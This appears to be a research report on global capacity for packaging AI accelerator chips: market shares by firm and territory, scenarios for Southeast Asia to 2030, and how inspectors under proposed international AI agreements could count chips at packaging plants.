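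ASE is growing quickly from a small base. At the time of the earlier outsourcing, SPIL could process 40,000 to 50,000 CoWoS-type wafers a year, or about 4,000 a month. According to TrendForce, equipment makers expected ASE as a whole to more than triple its capacity to 20,000–25,000 wafers a month, apparently by the end of 2026.

Another Taiwanese OSAT, Powertech, is trying to compete with CoWoS-L using square panels instead of round wafers. Its process builds wiring on both sides of the chips and joins the two layers with copper pillars. Several American AI chip companies have placed large orders, and Powertech planned to double its investment to NT$40 billion in 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Crunch Reportedly Pushes U.S. AI Chipmakers to Powertech*. The article also repeats a claim that the process costs about 30% less than CoWoS-L. The orders and investment plans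 are good evidence of demand, but they don't establish how many accelerators Powertech can already package.

### The United States, South Korea and China

Intel is the main alternative to TSMC in the United States. It packages chips with EMIB and Foveros in New Mexico, where it trained many of the engineers for its Penang plant. Intel has shipped more than 150 million EMIB and Foveros packages, according to 聯合新聞網. Most were probably processors for laptops and servers, so the figure shows Intel's long experience with the processes but is weak evidence of its experience with accelerators.

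Analysts cited in 聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* expect Intel's EMIB-T capacity to equal 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers per month in 2027. That capacity was presumably smaller in 2026, when Intel had only begun its first production of a large EMIB-T package. TSMC makes advanced wafers in Arizona but has no packaging plant operating there yet, so it must package those chips elsewhere or use another company.

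South Korea's role depends mostly on Amkor, an American company with large plants there. According to 聯合新聞網, Amkor has begun assembling EMIB packages for Intel in Incheon to help with orders from large AI customers. In December 2026 Intel said its work with Amkor to expand EMIB assembly was on schedule. The arrangement extends Intel's packaging to another company and another country, but the work stays with American-owned companies.

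Amkor is also expanding for Nvidia. In October 2026 they announced a $1.3 billion agreement for South Korea, which brought the total for their agreements there and in Arizona to $3 billion. Amkor said Nvidia is paying part of the money in advance, which makes the commitment stronger than an ordinary sales forecast. In November Amkor broke ground on a building in Gwangju for AI packaging, according to Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026). The building does not add capacity yet, but Amkor already had some accelerator work. DIGITIMES reported orders from Nvidia in 2025.

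Chinese companies package accelerators mainly for Chinese designers. DIGITIMES names SJ Semiconductor as a packager for Huawei, the largest of these designers. The volume of this packaging is hard to estimate because published figures for CoWoS capacity mostly cover TSMC and its partners, and Epoch AI does not track Huawei.

HBM imports provide a rough check on China's packaging capacity. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, just before American restrictions took effect, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited by Epoch AI. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so the shipment would have been enough for 1.75 million of them. At 16 packages per wafer, as for the B200, packaging them all within a year would take about 9,000 wafers per month. The 910B has half as many stacks as the B200 and should need a smaller interposer, so the real figure would be lower. But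 Chinese companies had also bought HBM earlier in 2024, which would raise it. A capacity of 5,000 to 15,000 wafers per month seems reasonable, but this is only a guess.

### Shares by firm and territory

Estimates for the end of 2026 still put most of the packaging capacity in Taiwan, but the industry may be spreading out. DIGITIMES's *Global Expansion of 2.5D/3D Packaging* (April 2026) describes it as moving from a single centre to several, with Malaysia becoming an important extension outside Taiwan.

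The table combines them. It assumes monthly capacity of 120,000–140,000 wafers at TSMC, 50,000–60,000 at the OSATs (including 20,000–25,000 at ASE and SPIL), up to 10,000 at Intel, and 5,000–15,000 in China. The rest of the OSAT capacity belongs mostly to Amkor and Powertech. The middle estimate splits it evenly between Taiwan and South Korea, while the low and high estimates put all of it in one or the other.

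| Counted by | Firm or territory | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | TSMC | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Firm | ASE, including SPIL | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Firm | Other OSATs outside China | 12% | 16% | 22% |
| Firm | Intel | 0% | 2–3% | 5% |
| Firm | Chinese packagers | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Territory | Taiwan | 68% | 84% | 98% |
| Territory | South Korea | 0% | 8% | 26% |
| Territory | China | 2% | 5% | 8% |
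| Territory | United States | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Territory | Southeast Asia | 0% | under 1% | 5% |
| Territory | India | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Taiwan's share is larger than TSMC's because most of the work that TSMC cannot do goes to other companies in Taiwan. It is also more uncertain, because the published figure for OSATs covers several companies with plants in different places. If Amkor held most of the unassigned capacity, South Korea would already be a substantial second location. A breakdown of the OSAT figure by plant would reduce this uncertainty more than a better estimate for TSMC would.

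In the middle estimate, American companies control about 11% of capacity, but only about 2% is in the United States. Most of the difference is Amkor's capacity in South Korea. The American government could therefore influence more of the industry through American companies than through plants in the United States, though inspectors would need South Korea's permission to enter Amkor's plants there.

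These shares probably understate TSMC's lead for two reasons. First, the OSAT figure may include WoS lines, which finish modules that TSMC has already assembled. Counting those wafers at both TSMC and ASE would inflate the industry total and lower TSMC's apparent share. Second, other companies do not use all their capacity for accelerators. DIGITIMES estimated that CoWoS-like processes at other companies would make up 28% of the combined capacity in 2026, but expected them to package only about 8% of high-end data-centre accelerators in 2025. The figures are for different years and not directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that TSMC's share of finished accelerators is well above its share of capacity.

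Southeast Asia's share depends almost entirely on Intel's plants in Malaysia. The $1.3 billion of HBM reportedly shipped to Malaysia could suggest a much larger share. The reports do not include the shipping period, but the amount shipped to Taiwan was less than the world's average monthly spending on HBM at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. If the Malaysian shipments also covered about a month, packaging that memory would have taken the equivalent of about 28,000 CoWoS wafers that month.

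That is more than analysts expect from all of Intel's EMIB-T lines in 2027. Much of the memory probably went to Malaysia for some other purpose. The other possibility is that analysts have badly underestimated Intel, in which case Malaysia's share could exceed a tenth. Singapore, Vietnam and India have no confirmed accelerator packaging.

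## How long a new plant takes to matter

Micron took 32 months to get from its June 2023 agreement to commercial production at Sanand. No new accelerator packaging plant in Southeast Asia or Arizona has reached volume output yet, so the best available evidence on how long one takes comes from finished ordinary plants and the published timetables of plants that are harder to build.

### Five plants compared

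Companies seldom announce when a customer qualifies a line, so the table puts qualification and output in one column.

| Plant | Type of work | Pledge | Building | Equipment | Qualification and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Sanand | Ordinary assembly | June 2023 | Begun September 2023 | Pilot machines by February 2024 | Commercial production February 2026 |
| Amkor, Bac Ninh | Ordinary assembly | Before October 2023 | Opened October 2023 | Installed by the third quarter of 2024 | Operating from the third quarter of 2024; still increasing output in April 2026 |
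| Intel, Penang | Accelerator packaging | December 2021 | Begun late 2021; almost finished December 2026 | Mostly due in 2027–28 | First phase starting; no volume output |
| Amkor, Arizona | Accelerator packaging | Second phase: September 2026 | First phase begun 2025; second phase due late 2027 to end of 2029 | Not yet | None |
| TSMC, Arizona | Accelerator packaging | Applying for a permit in January 2026 | Begun by April 2026 | Not yet | Planned before 2029 |

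Amkor's Bac Ninh plant took nine to eleven months to go from its opening ceremony to official operation. Expanding an existing site can be quicker than starting a new one. The Dutch chipmaker NXP began building an ordinary assembly and test plant beside its existing one in Petaling Jaya, Malaysia, in August 2026, and expects output to rise from the first quarter of 2028, according to IO+'s *NXP breaks ground on major new chip plant in Malaysia* (2026). That would be 17 to 19 months after construction began.

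Intel originally planned to take about three years in Penang, and the delay to five came largely from its financial trouble. TSMC has allowed less than three years for Arizona. Kevin Zhang, one of TSMC's deputy operations chiefs, said the goal was to have CoWoS and 3D stacking there "before 2029", according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*. On these schedules, an accelerator packaging plant takes about as long to build as Micron's memory plant did, but more can go wrong after the building is finished.

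Five plants are too few to give an average, especially since the only two with commercial output do ordinary assembly. We also can't use them to separate the difficulty of the work from the effects of the company, the country and the subsidy. They do suggest that it takes at least most of a year to go from a finished building to saleable output. TSMC's second wafer fab in Arizona fits this pattern. Equipment was due to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*), and TSMC plans mass production for the third quarter of 2027.

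This minimum limits which plants could matter by 2028. If Intel installs machines in Penang during 2028, most of them will add to output in 2029. A company that pledged a new plant in 2027 and matched Micron's pace would start production between September 2029 and August 2030. Any accelerator packaging in the region in 2028 will therefore almost certainly take place in buildings that already exist.

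### What slows accelerator packaging

A new entrant first has to get the machines, and TSMC and the Taiwanese OSATs are buying many of the same ones. CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, and the shortage has spread to packaging equipment, substrates and raw materials, according to TrendForce research reported in SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026). Equipment suppliers with full order books will probably serve their largest regular customers first, so a newcomer in Malaysia or India would have to wait behind them.

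The next problem is yield. Intel's EMIB-T yields had reached 90% by August 2026, according to *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026). TSMC claims more than 98% for its largest CoWoS packages. At those rates, out of 10,000 packages, Intel would lose 1,000 and TSMC fewer than 200, along with the processors and memory inside them. Intel is improving, though. In December it said that yields on its nine-reticle package were ahead of its year-end target and that it had found no serious reliability problem, 聯合新聞網 reported.

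Substrate defects would reduce output further. Suppliers of EMIB-T substrates were aiming for an initial yield of about 50%. If they achieved only that and Intel's assembly yield stayed at 90%, every 100 substrates started would produce 45 good packages. Penang has the advantage of a nearby substrate maker. According to The Business Times' *As Malaysia’s chip goals morph into a multi-state model*, the Austrian company AT&S makes substrates for AMD's high-performance chips at Kulim, about 40 kilometres away. But AT&S would need to learn to embed Intel's bridges before that plant could relieve the shortage of EMIB-T substrates.

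Customer qualification adds months that more spending can't easily remove. Hu and colleagues' 1,500-hour heat test alone takes two months, and a failure can mean changing the design and starting again. In 2026, Intel worked on more than 20 test vehicles for outside customers. Intel and the customer use these trial packages to check the assembly process, the connections between chips, and the HBM before they commit to a product. This work should make later products easier to approve, but a customer will still want to test the Penang line that packages its chips.

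In July 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, gave a longer figure of more than five years to develop a technology and product, prepare the capacity and reach high volume, according to *TSMC Expands Arizona Investment by $100B as Earnings Soar*. He was talking about advanced chips as a whole, so the figure is too long for a company that copies a working packaging line into a new building. It is a better guide for a company such as Tata, which would also have to learn the process.

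Staffing a plant with engineers who already know the process is the quickest way to shorten that learning. Intel lost some of this advantage in early 2025, when it moved the last of its Penang engineers to New Mexico. It can send people back, but it also needs them in New Mexico. Amkor will also compete for experienced staff, since it expects to employ more than 3,500 people at its Arizona campus once both phases are running.

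The main drawback of packaging chips far from where they are made is probably that failures are harder to diagnose. When a package fails and it is unclear whether the processor, the memory or the assembly was at fault, engineers from three companies have to find the cause, which is easier if they work near each other. This favours Taiwan and, increasingly, Arizona, because Southeast Asia has no leading-edge logic fab. Shipping is a smaller problem, since chips are light and valuable, and a flight from Taiwan or South Korea to Penang adds days to a process that takes weeks.

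### What speeds it up

Still, the CoWoS shortage gives companies a strong reason to build. TSMC charges about $10,000 for a CoWoS wafer, as much as for a wafer of 7-nanometre chips, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). At that price, a line that processed 10,000 wafers a month would bring in about $1.2 billion a year.

Packaging equipment also costs much less than a leading-edge fab's. A fab needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest features on a chip, and each costs more than $150 million, but CoWoS doesn't need them. Intel's equipment and automation budget for Penang in 2027 and 2028 is $2.7 billion, which would buy at most 18 of these machines. Including infrastructure, the Penang plant will cost about $5.6 billion, while the single wafer fab that TSMC is considering in Texas would cost $22.6 billion. More companies and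 governments can therefore afford to enter packaging than chipmaking, if they can achieve good enough yields and win customers.

Buyers also want a second source, even when TSMC's packaging is better. According to Liang's *Intel targets entry-level advanced packaging, draws interest from Google and Amazon*, Nvidia is reportedly considering giving Intel up to a quarter of the packaging for Feynman, a future generation of accelerators. The plan is unconfirmed, but it would be a much larger commitment than a trial. Intel has made it easier for buyers to add a second source by letting them use it for only some steps, so a designer can buy processor dies from TSMC and have Intel package them.

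Some buyers are paying in advance. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to give Amkor $1.5 billion to expand packaging and testing in Arizona (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). A prepayment funds the machines and gives the customer a strong reason to qualify the line quickly. So far Nvidia has directed this money to Arizona and South Korea. A similar agreement for Bac Ninh or Penang would be an early sign that accelerator packaging was about to spread there.

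Subsidies have had a similar effect. Intel reopened a dormant plant in New Mexico for packaging in January 2024, helped by $500 million from the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises chip factories, according to Ars Technica's *Intel is going all-in on advanced chip packaging* (2026). TSMC secured up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for its American investments under the same law. It has told Texas officials that a property tax cut would decide whether it builds there, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. If a tax cut can decide where a company as profitable as TSMC builds a fab, subsidies probably influence where packaging plants are built too.

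Amkor's Arizona campus will cost $12 billion for 93,000 square metres of clean room, or about $129,000 per square metre, compared with about $85,000 for Intel's Penang plant. The comparison is crude because the two will contain different machines, but it suggests that building in Arizona is considerably more expensive.

Tariffs could shift this balance. President Trump has pressed Taiwan to concentrate less chipmaking on the island, and Malaysia fears losing its exemptions from American chip tariffs. A tariff on chips packaged abroad would make Arizona more attractive than Penang. But it would have less effect if it exempted accelerators imported inside finished servers, and it would not affect those bound for data centres in other countries. Tariffs can also change faster than anyone can build a plant, so they are a weak basis for a ten-year investment unless customers have also signed contracts.

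### Plans outside Taiwan to 2030

Arizona has the largest plans. In September 2026, Amkor announced that customers had already committed to more clean room space than the 33,000 square metres in its first phase, so it would add another 60,000 in a second. This raised the planned investment from $7 billion to $12 billion, according to ABC15's *Amkor nearly doubles Peoria investment to $12B as customer demand fills capacity*. Amkor expects to finish the second phase at the end of 2029. If installing equipment and qualifying the plant then take most of a year, the second phase will add little capacity before late 2030.

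TSMC has been more tentative about packaging in Arizona than about wafers. In April 2026, it planned to open its first packaging plant there by 2029 (Reuters, *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029*, 2026). Three months later, TSMC raised its planned investment in the state to $265 billion, for ten wafer fabs and two packaging plants, but the second packaging plant may depend on market conditions, according to TrendForce.

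In South Korea, Amkor's new building in Gwangju is the main addition to accelerator packaging. Two other projects would ease the shortage of HBM, which limits every plant that joins HBM to processors. Samsung planned to start an $884 million expansion of HBM packaging at Onyang in October 2026 and begin production in 2029, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged packaging* (2026). SK hynix approved another $4.8 billion in July to speed up P&T7, a large packaging plant. Neither project would necessarily create a new place to join HBM to processors.

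Japan is further behind. The foundry Rapidus is adding packaging and chip analysis around its site in Hokkaido, but it is a newcomer trying to establish leading-edge chipmaking at the same time, so its packaging is better treated as a development project than as capacity for 2028. TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto has a firmer date, with 3-nanometre production due in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan. But that plant will make wafers, which TSMC could send to Taiwan for packaging. DIGITIMES expects OSATs to expand 2.5D and 3D packaging in Japan, so this could change by 2030.

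Capacity in Taiwan is growing too. In October 2026 Wei said TSMC would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years, and five or six abroad (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). About 70% of the new plants would therefore be in Taiwan. They include a site in Chiayi county that is becoming one of the world's biggest for packaging (Morningstar, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*). Capacity elsewhere could grow several times over and still gain only a few percentage points of the world total.

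### If the shortage eases

TrendForce said in May 2026 that the shortage might ease slightly in 2027, as TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity by more than 60% and passed more work to other companies. Investors forecast similar growth in TSMC's capacity, from about 1.3 million wafers in 2026 to 2 million in 2027, an increase of 54%.

These forecasts may be too optimistic because fewer of the larger new packages fit on a wafer. If TSMC processed 60% more wafers but moved from B200-sized interposers to Rubin-sized ones, it would make only 20% more packages. TSMC plans packages of 14 reticles by 2028. A square interposer that size would be nearly 110 millimetres wide, and only about three would fit on a round wafer. Panels could hold more, but TSMC does not yet mass-produce them. Intel's EMIB avoids the problem because it has no large interposer, so bigger packages may help Intel even if TSMC has spare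 CoWoS lines.

An end to the shortage could slow the spread of packaging. Many customers are looking at Intel and the OSATs because they can't get enough CoWoS. If TSMC could serve them all, they would have less reason to risk expensive processors and memory on a line with a 90% yield. TSMC would also want to fill its own plants before paying others to do the work. Wei said in October that the company had no intention of leaving business to competitors. Packaging prices might also fall, which would hurt new plants most because they have the lowest yields.

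But a looser market could also help newcomers by making machines and substrates easier to buy and freeing chip designers' engineers to qualify a second supplier. The political reasons for moving away from Taiwan would remain. TSMC's ten-year contract with Amkor and the money Nvidia has prepaid would also remain, since neither company is likely to abandon a half-built plant when the market loosens.

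If the packaging shortage eased, dispersal to Southeast Asia would probably slow more than dispersal to Arizona. Contracts, prepayments and American policy support the Arizona plants, whereas an OSAT in Malaysia would depend more on overflow from Taiwan. Intel's plant in Penang falls between the two, because Intel is committed to it but could fill it with its own server processors if outside customers went back to TSMC.

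### Three scenarios for 2028 and 2030

The scenarios below show what share of the world's accelerator packaging capacity Southeast Asia and India would have under stated assumptions. They are not forecasts. All figures are year-end capacity in CoWoS-equivalent wafers per month, and they exclude plants that only stack HBM or do WoS.

All three start from a world total of 200,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026, close to the middle of current estimates. Capacity then grows by 60% in 2027, 25% in 2028 and 15% in each of the next two years. This gives 400,000 at the end of 2028 and about 530,000 at the end of 2030. The 2027 rate follows TrendForce's forecast for TSMC, and the later rates are based on the assumption that growth slows as the shortage eases.

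Intel's capacity is the most important assumption. In the slow scenario, it barely grows in 2028 beyond the 15,000–20,000 wafers per month that analysts expect for 2027, and Intel does most of the work in New Mexico and South Korea. In the middle scenario, capacity grows steadily and Intel does half of its accelerator work in Penang. In the fast scenario, several large customers move to Intel, most of their work goes to Penang, and ASE installs full accelerator packaging lines there. Amkor also has a complete line in Bac Ninh by 2030, and India has a small one.

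| Assumption or result | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel worldwide, 2028 | 20,000 | 35,000 | 50,000 |
| Intel worldwide, 2030 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Penang's share of Intel's capacity | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Intel Penang, 2028 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| Intel Penang, 2030 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| ASE Penang, 2028 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| ASE Penang, 2030 | 0 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
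| Amkor Bac Ninh, 2030 (none in 2028) | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| India, 2030 (none in 2028) | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Regional share, 2028** | **1%** | **4%** | **10%** |
| **Regional share, 2030** | **1%** | **7%** | **19%** |

Intel's revenue expectations give a rough check on these scenarios. At $10,000 per wafer, Intel's worldwide capacity in the middle scenario would earn $4.2 billion in 2028 if the lines were full all year. Liang reports that outside packaging customers could bring Intel several billion dollars, so the middle scenario is plausible. The fast scenario would require $12 billion in revenue in 2030. It would also require Intel to solve its substrate shortage and ASE to start installing equipment in Penang by about 2027.

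The 2028 figure in the fast scenario is the least likely, because Intel would have to install and qualify nearly everything within two years. If half of its planned capacity in Penang slipped into 2029, the region's 2028 share would fall from 10% to just under 6%. The 2030 shares depend more on growth elsewhere. If world capacity stopped growing after 2028 but the region's plans went ahead, its 2030 share would be 9% in the middle scenario and 25% in the fast one.

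Malaysia accounts for nearly all the capacity in every scenario. Even in the fast scenario, Vietnam and India together have about 2% of the world total in 2030. Intel, ASE and Amkor run the Malaysian and Vietnamese lines, and they already package accelerators or finish them elsewhere.

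## What inspectors could count at a packaging plant

Plans to count AI chips at packaging plants are still only proposals. They come mostly from researchers studying how governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Most of these researchers would track new chips before they reach a data centre. Few describe what inspectors would do at a packaging plant, and some mention only fabs.

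### What the proposals would monitor

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the most far-reaching proposal, a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest AI training runs. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow every new AI chip until its owner installed it in a declared data centre. Monitoring would begin with the factories that make HBM and processor dies, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. A plant where inspectors could not track the chips would have to stop making them until the treaty's technical body approved its monitoring arrangements. A future annex would set out exactly which activities to monitor and how.

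In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) rely more heavily on packaging. They argue that governments can monitor chip production because so few companies control it. Their first example is TSMC's dominance in CoWoS, for which they see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. They also cite the three HBM makers, TSMC's hold on advanced logic, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. If tracking failed, they think governments could halt production because there are so few plants. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which could be serious at a packaging plant.

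Earlier work concentrates on fabs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits at fabs, which they think governments could introduce within a year. They also suggest a register of important production sites and records of components as they change hands, both of which could include packaging plants. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) do not mention packaging. They would have inspectors estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. That estimate could limit how many dies a fab claimed to make, but it would not show how many became accelerators.

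Two other proposals are less specific about production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the owners and locations of random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction. "Manufacture" could mean the fab, the packaging plant or both. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) is mainly about checking what data centres compute, though Koopmanschap and Barten list fab inspections and production tracking among its methods. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which six would track chip production and three would inspect fabs. Their comparison has no separate entry for packaging plants.

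### Why packaging is a good place to count

An inspector may not be able to tell what processor dies and memory stacks will be used for until packaging combines them in one product. Scher and colleagues note that current AI chips are easy to identify by their large amount of HBM and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The memory is easier to see than the circuits. In an Nvidia B200, eight memory stacks surround two very large dies, and an inspector could recognise this layout before the lid goes on, or in an X-ray afterwards.

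Inspectors would also have fewer irrelevant products to sort through than at a fab, because most CoWoS wafers are for AI accelerators. Some are for other products, so inspectors would need a list of what the plant makes and would have to check samples against it.

Packaging is also the first stage at which each accelerator can have its own identity. Plants already engrave codes on packages and test each package before shipment. A secret key inside the chip would be harder to copy than an engraved code. According to Scher and Thiergart, some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, already contain such a key, although it is unclear how well the key would resist a government trying to extract it. Inspectors could record the code and the electronic identity at the final test, then later look for the same chip in a data centre.

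The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require member governments to submit a register of the chip clusters in their territory, with serial numbers where available, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips. The packaging plant's records could supply the first entry for each new accelerator. Without that entry, inspectors at a data centre could confirm that the declared chips were present but would not know whether others were missing.

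### What a count at packaging would miss

Counting accelerators doesn't show how they will be used, because the same chip can train a new model or run an old one. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that owners describe their computing truthfully, that the computing follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Packaging records help only with the last task.

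Inspections at packaging plants help only with new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Inspectors who arrived at every packaging plant tomorrow would learn nothing about the other 4.5 million, which a government could use to break an agreement without acquiring any new chips.

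Some dies might never reach a monitored packaging plant. About 60 dies the size of those in a B200 fit on a wafer, so one missing wafer could supply up to 30 accelerators if another plant could package them. Inspectors at the monitored plant would notice the loss only if they compared its deliveries with the fab's shipments, and they would need to do the same for HBM. This is a good reason to start monitoring at fabrication, as Scher and colleagues propose.

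Other chips don't need accelerator packaging. Consumer graphics processors can do some AI work, and they generally use memory outside the package. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis. Excluding them is reasonable for an agreement about the largest AI systems, but would become a problem if smaller or less specialised machines could produce dangerous systems.

### A month of material accounting

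Material accounting means comparing what enters a plant with what leaves it. Chips suit this method because inspectors can count them one by one, whereas they would have to weigh or measure a powder or a liquid. The sum is:

unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − scrap − closing stock

A hypothetical plant processes 1,000 interposer wafers a month, enough for about 16,000 packages the size of a B200. Each package needs two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. The figures below are invented. "Stock" includes parts on unfinished packages.

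| | Processor dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| Deliveries | 32,000 | 128,000 |
| Shipped in 15,200 good packages | 30,400 | 121,600 |
| Scrapped in 640 failed packages | 1,280 | 5,120 |
| Closing stock | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **320** | **1,280** |

The plant is missing four memory stacks for every missing die, the same ratio as in a finished B200, so it may have lost 160 complete accelerators. If only the memory were missing, a miscounted delivery would be a more likely explanation. Inspectors should therefore count both parts, even though either count alone would reveal a shortage.

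The plant might still have an innocent explanation, such as having sent 160 failed packages to a customer's laboratory and forgotten to record them as scrap. Inspectors could check this by asking for the laboratory's receipt, the test results and the records of the machines that attached the dies. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous evidence in AI verification generally: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause (which would mean stopping the line at a packaging plant) and partial penalties.

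Scrap is the weakest part of the calculation because a plant could remove working packages and record them as failed. If the plant had recorded 800 failed packages instead of 640, the count would balance even if 160 of those packages worked and were gone. The draft treaty therefore treats defective chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and it bans salvaging parts from them without permission. A packaging plant would have to store its failed packages securely until inspectors could watch them being destroyed.

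Inspectors could test a random sample of the packages in the store rather than every one. If 160 of the 800 were missing or fake, a sample of 14 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Deciding what counts as a failure would be harder, because an accelerator with a faulty section may be unfit for sale at full price but still useful for training a model. Inspectors would therefore need their own definition of scrap.

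### How a 1% error grows

The number of accelerators represented by a 1% error grows in proportion to the plant's output. The table again assumes packages the size of a B200. Its last row is close to TSMC's estimated capacity across all its plants at the end of 2026.

| Interposer wafers per month | Packages started per month | 1% of one month | 1% of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 160 | 1,920 |
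| 5,000 | 80,000 | 800 | 9,600 |
| 20,000 | 320,000 | 3,200 | 38,400 |
| 130,000 | 2.08 million | 20,800 | 250,000 |

Whether these numbers matter depends on the agreement. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and the smallest plant would take about a year to lose that many. But the draft treaty requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to complete a training run of the size the treaty bans. At the same efficiency, 160 would take about ten weeks and 20,800 about half a day. The B200 is faster than the H100, so the real times could be shorter.

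Inspectors could probably detect a steady loss over a year, even if they couldn't tell it from a miscount in the first month, because honest errors partly cancel out. Suppose honest mistakes at the smallest plant typically put the monthly figure off by 160 packages in either direction. If one month's mistakes don't affect the next, the total for the year is typically off by about 550 (160 multiplied by the square root of 12). A plant that lost 160 packages every month would be short by 1,920. By the end of the year, however, someone could have been using most of the missing accelerators for months.

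Inspectors would need far more precise records at a large plant. To notice 1,000 missing accelerators among the 25 million packages in the last row, their yearly count would have to be accurate to 0.004%. Floor area, electricity use and press estimates of capacity could not give them that accuracy, so they would need a list of individual serial numbers. The error would then not have to grow with the plant, because inspectors would be looking for particular accelerators instead of a small difference between two large totals.

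Stopping production is also a more credible threat against a small plant. At TSMC's price of about $10,000 per wafer, stopping a line that processes 1,000 wafers a month would cost its owner about $10 million a month. Stopping all of TSMC's CoWoS lines would cost about $1.3 billion a month in packaging alone and delay accelerators worth much more. Governments would probably tolerate many unanswered questions before stopping those lines.

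### Inspectors, cameras and checks at the gate

The closest precedent for checking what leaves a factory is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned most US and Soviet nuclear missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. According to Scher and colleagues, the treaty allowed 13 years of inspections at certain plants that had made such missiles. Inspectors could continuously monitor the perimeter and gates, an arrangement called portal monitoring. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the vehicles or the plant.

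Rivals have accepted foreign inspectors at the gates of very sensitive factories, an arrangement called portal monitoring. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with making more arms agreements politically realistic, and eventually with making the INF Treaty possible. An AI agreement could similarly become easier to negotiate once governments know how to check it.

But missiles are much easier to stop at a gate than chips. At about 50 grams each, the 160 missing accelerators in the example would weigh 8 kilograms and fit in a suitcase. One van could carry the plant's entire monthly output of about 760 kilograms. Inspectors would have to scan bags and parcels as well as lorries, and compare the serial numbers in each shipment with those recorded at the final test.

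Scher and Thiergart suggest portal monitoring at data centres too. Inspectors could then put a tamper-evident seal on each container at the packaging plant and check it when the chips arrive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras to monitor civilian nuclear sites.

Inside the plant, cameras would be most useful at the final test and in the scrap store. Resident inspectors could investigate anything unusual before the chips left. American regulators already station inspectors at sites in other industries. Every commercial nuclear power plant has two resident inspectors, and meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Staffing one post day and night takes at least five people working 40-hour weeks, so a plant with inspectors at both the gate and the final test would need at least ten.

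In CoWoS packaging, one company may attach the chips to the interposer (CoW) and another may mount the result on a substrate (WoS). Inspectors who worked only at the second plant would miss any modules that disappeared on the way. They would need to count modules leaving the first plant, even though the accelerators would not receive their final markings and tests until later.

### Trade secrets and consent

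Companies would have good reasons to object. Anyone who saw the accounts in the example could calculate the plant's yield, which its competitors would like to know. Records for each customer would also show how many accelerators Nvidia or AMD was about to sell, information that could move share prices. An inspector on the production floor might learn how the company aligned the chips or kept large packages flat.

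Portal monitoring can reduce the risk of exposing trade secrets because inspectors do most of their work at the edges of the plant. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting inspectors' access for this reason, and Baker and colleagues note that escorts have accompanied nuclear inspectors for decades. An international agency could also keep the detailed accounts and tell governments only whether they balanced, though governments would then have to trust the agency. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements, but they mainly mean military and other secret uses of AI. Baker and colleagues consider records of who owns chips less sensitive than records of what the chips compute, so a packaging plant may be one of the easier places to accept inspectors.

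The host government would still have to agree to inspections, and for most accelerator packaging that government is Taiwan's. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council. China claims Taiwan as its territory and might object if Taiwan signed as a separate country. Taiwan would have reason to keep Chinese inspectors out of its most valuable factories. Taiwan and China might both accept inspectors from other countries, working under a separate arrangement with Taiwan.

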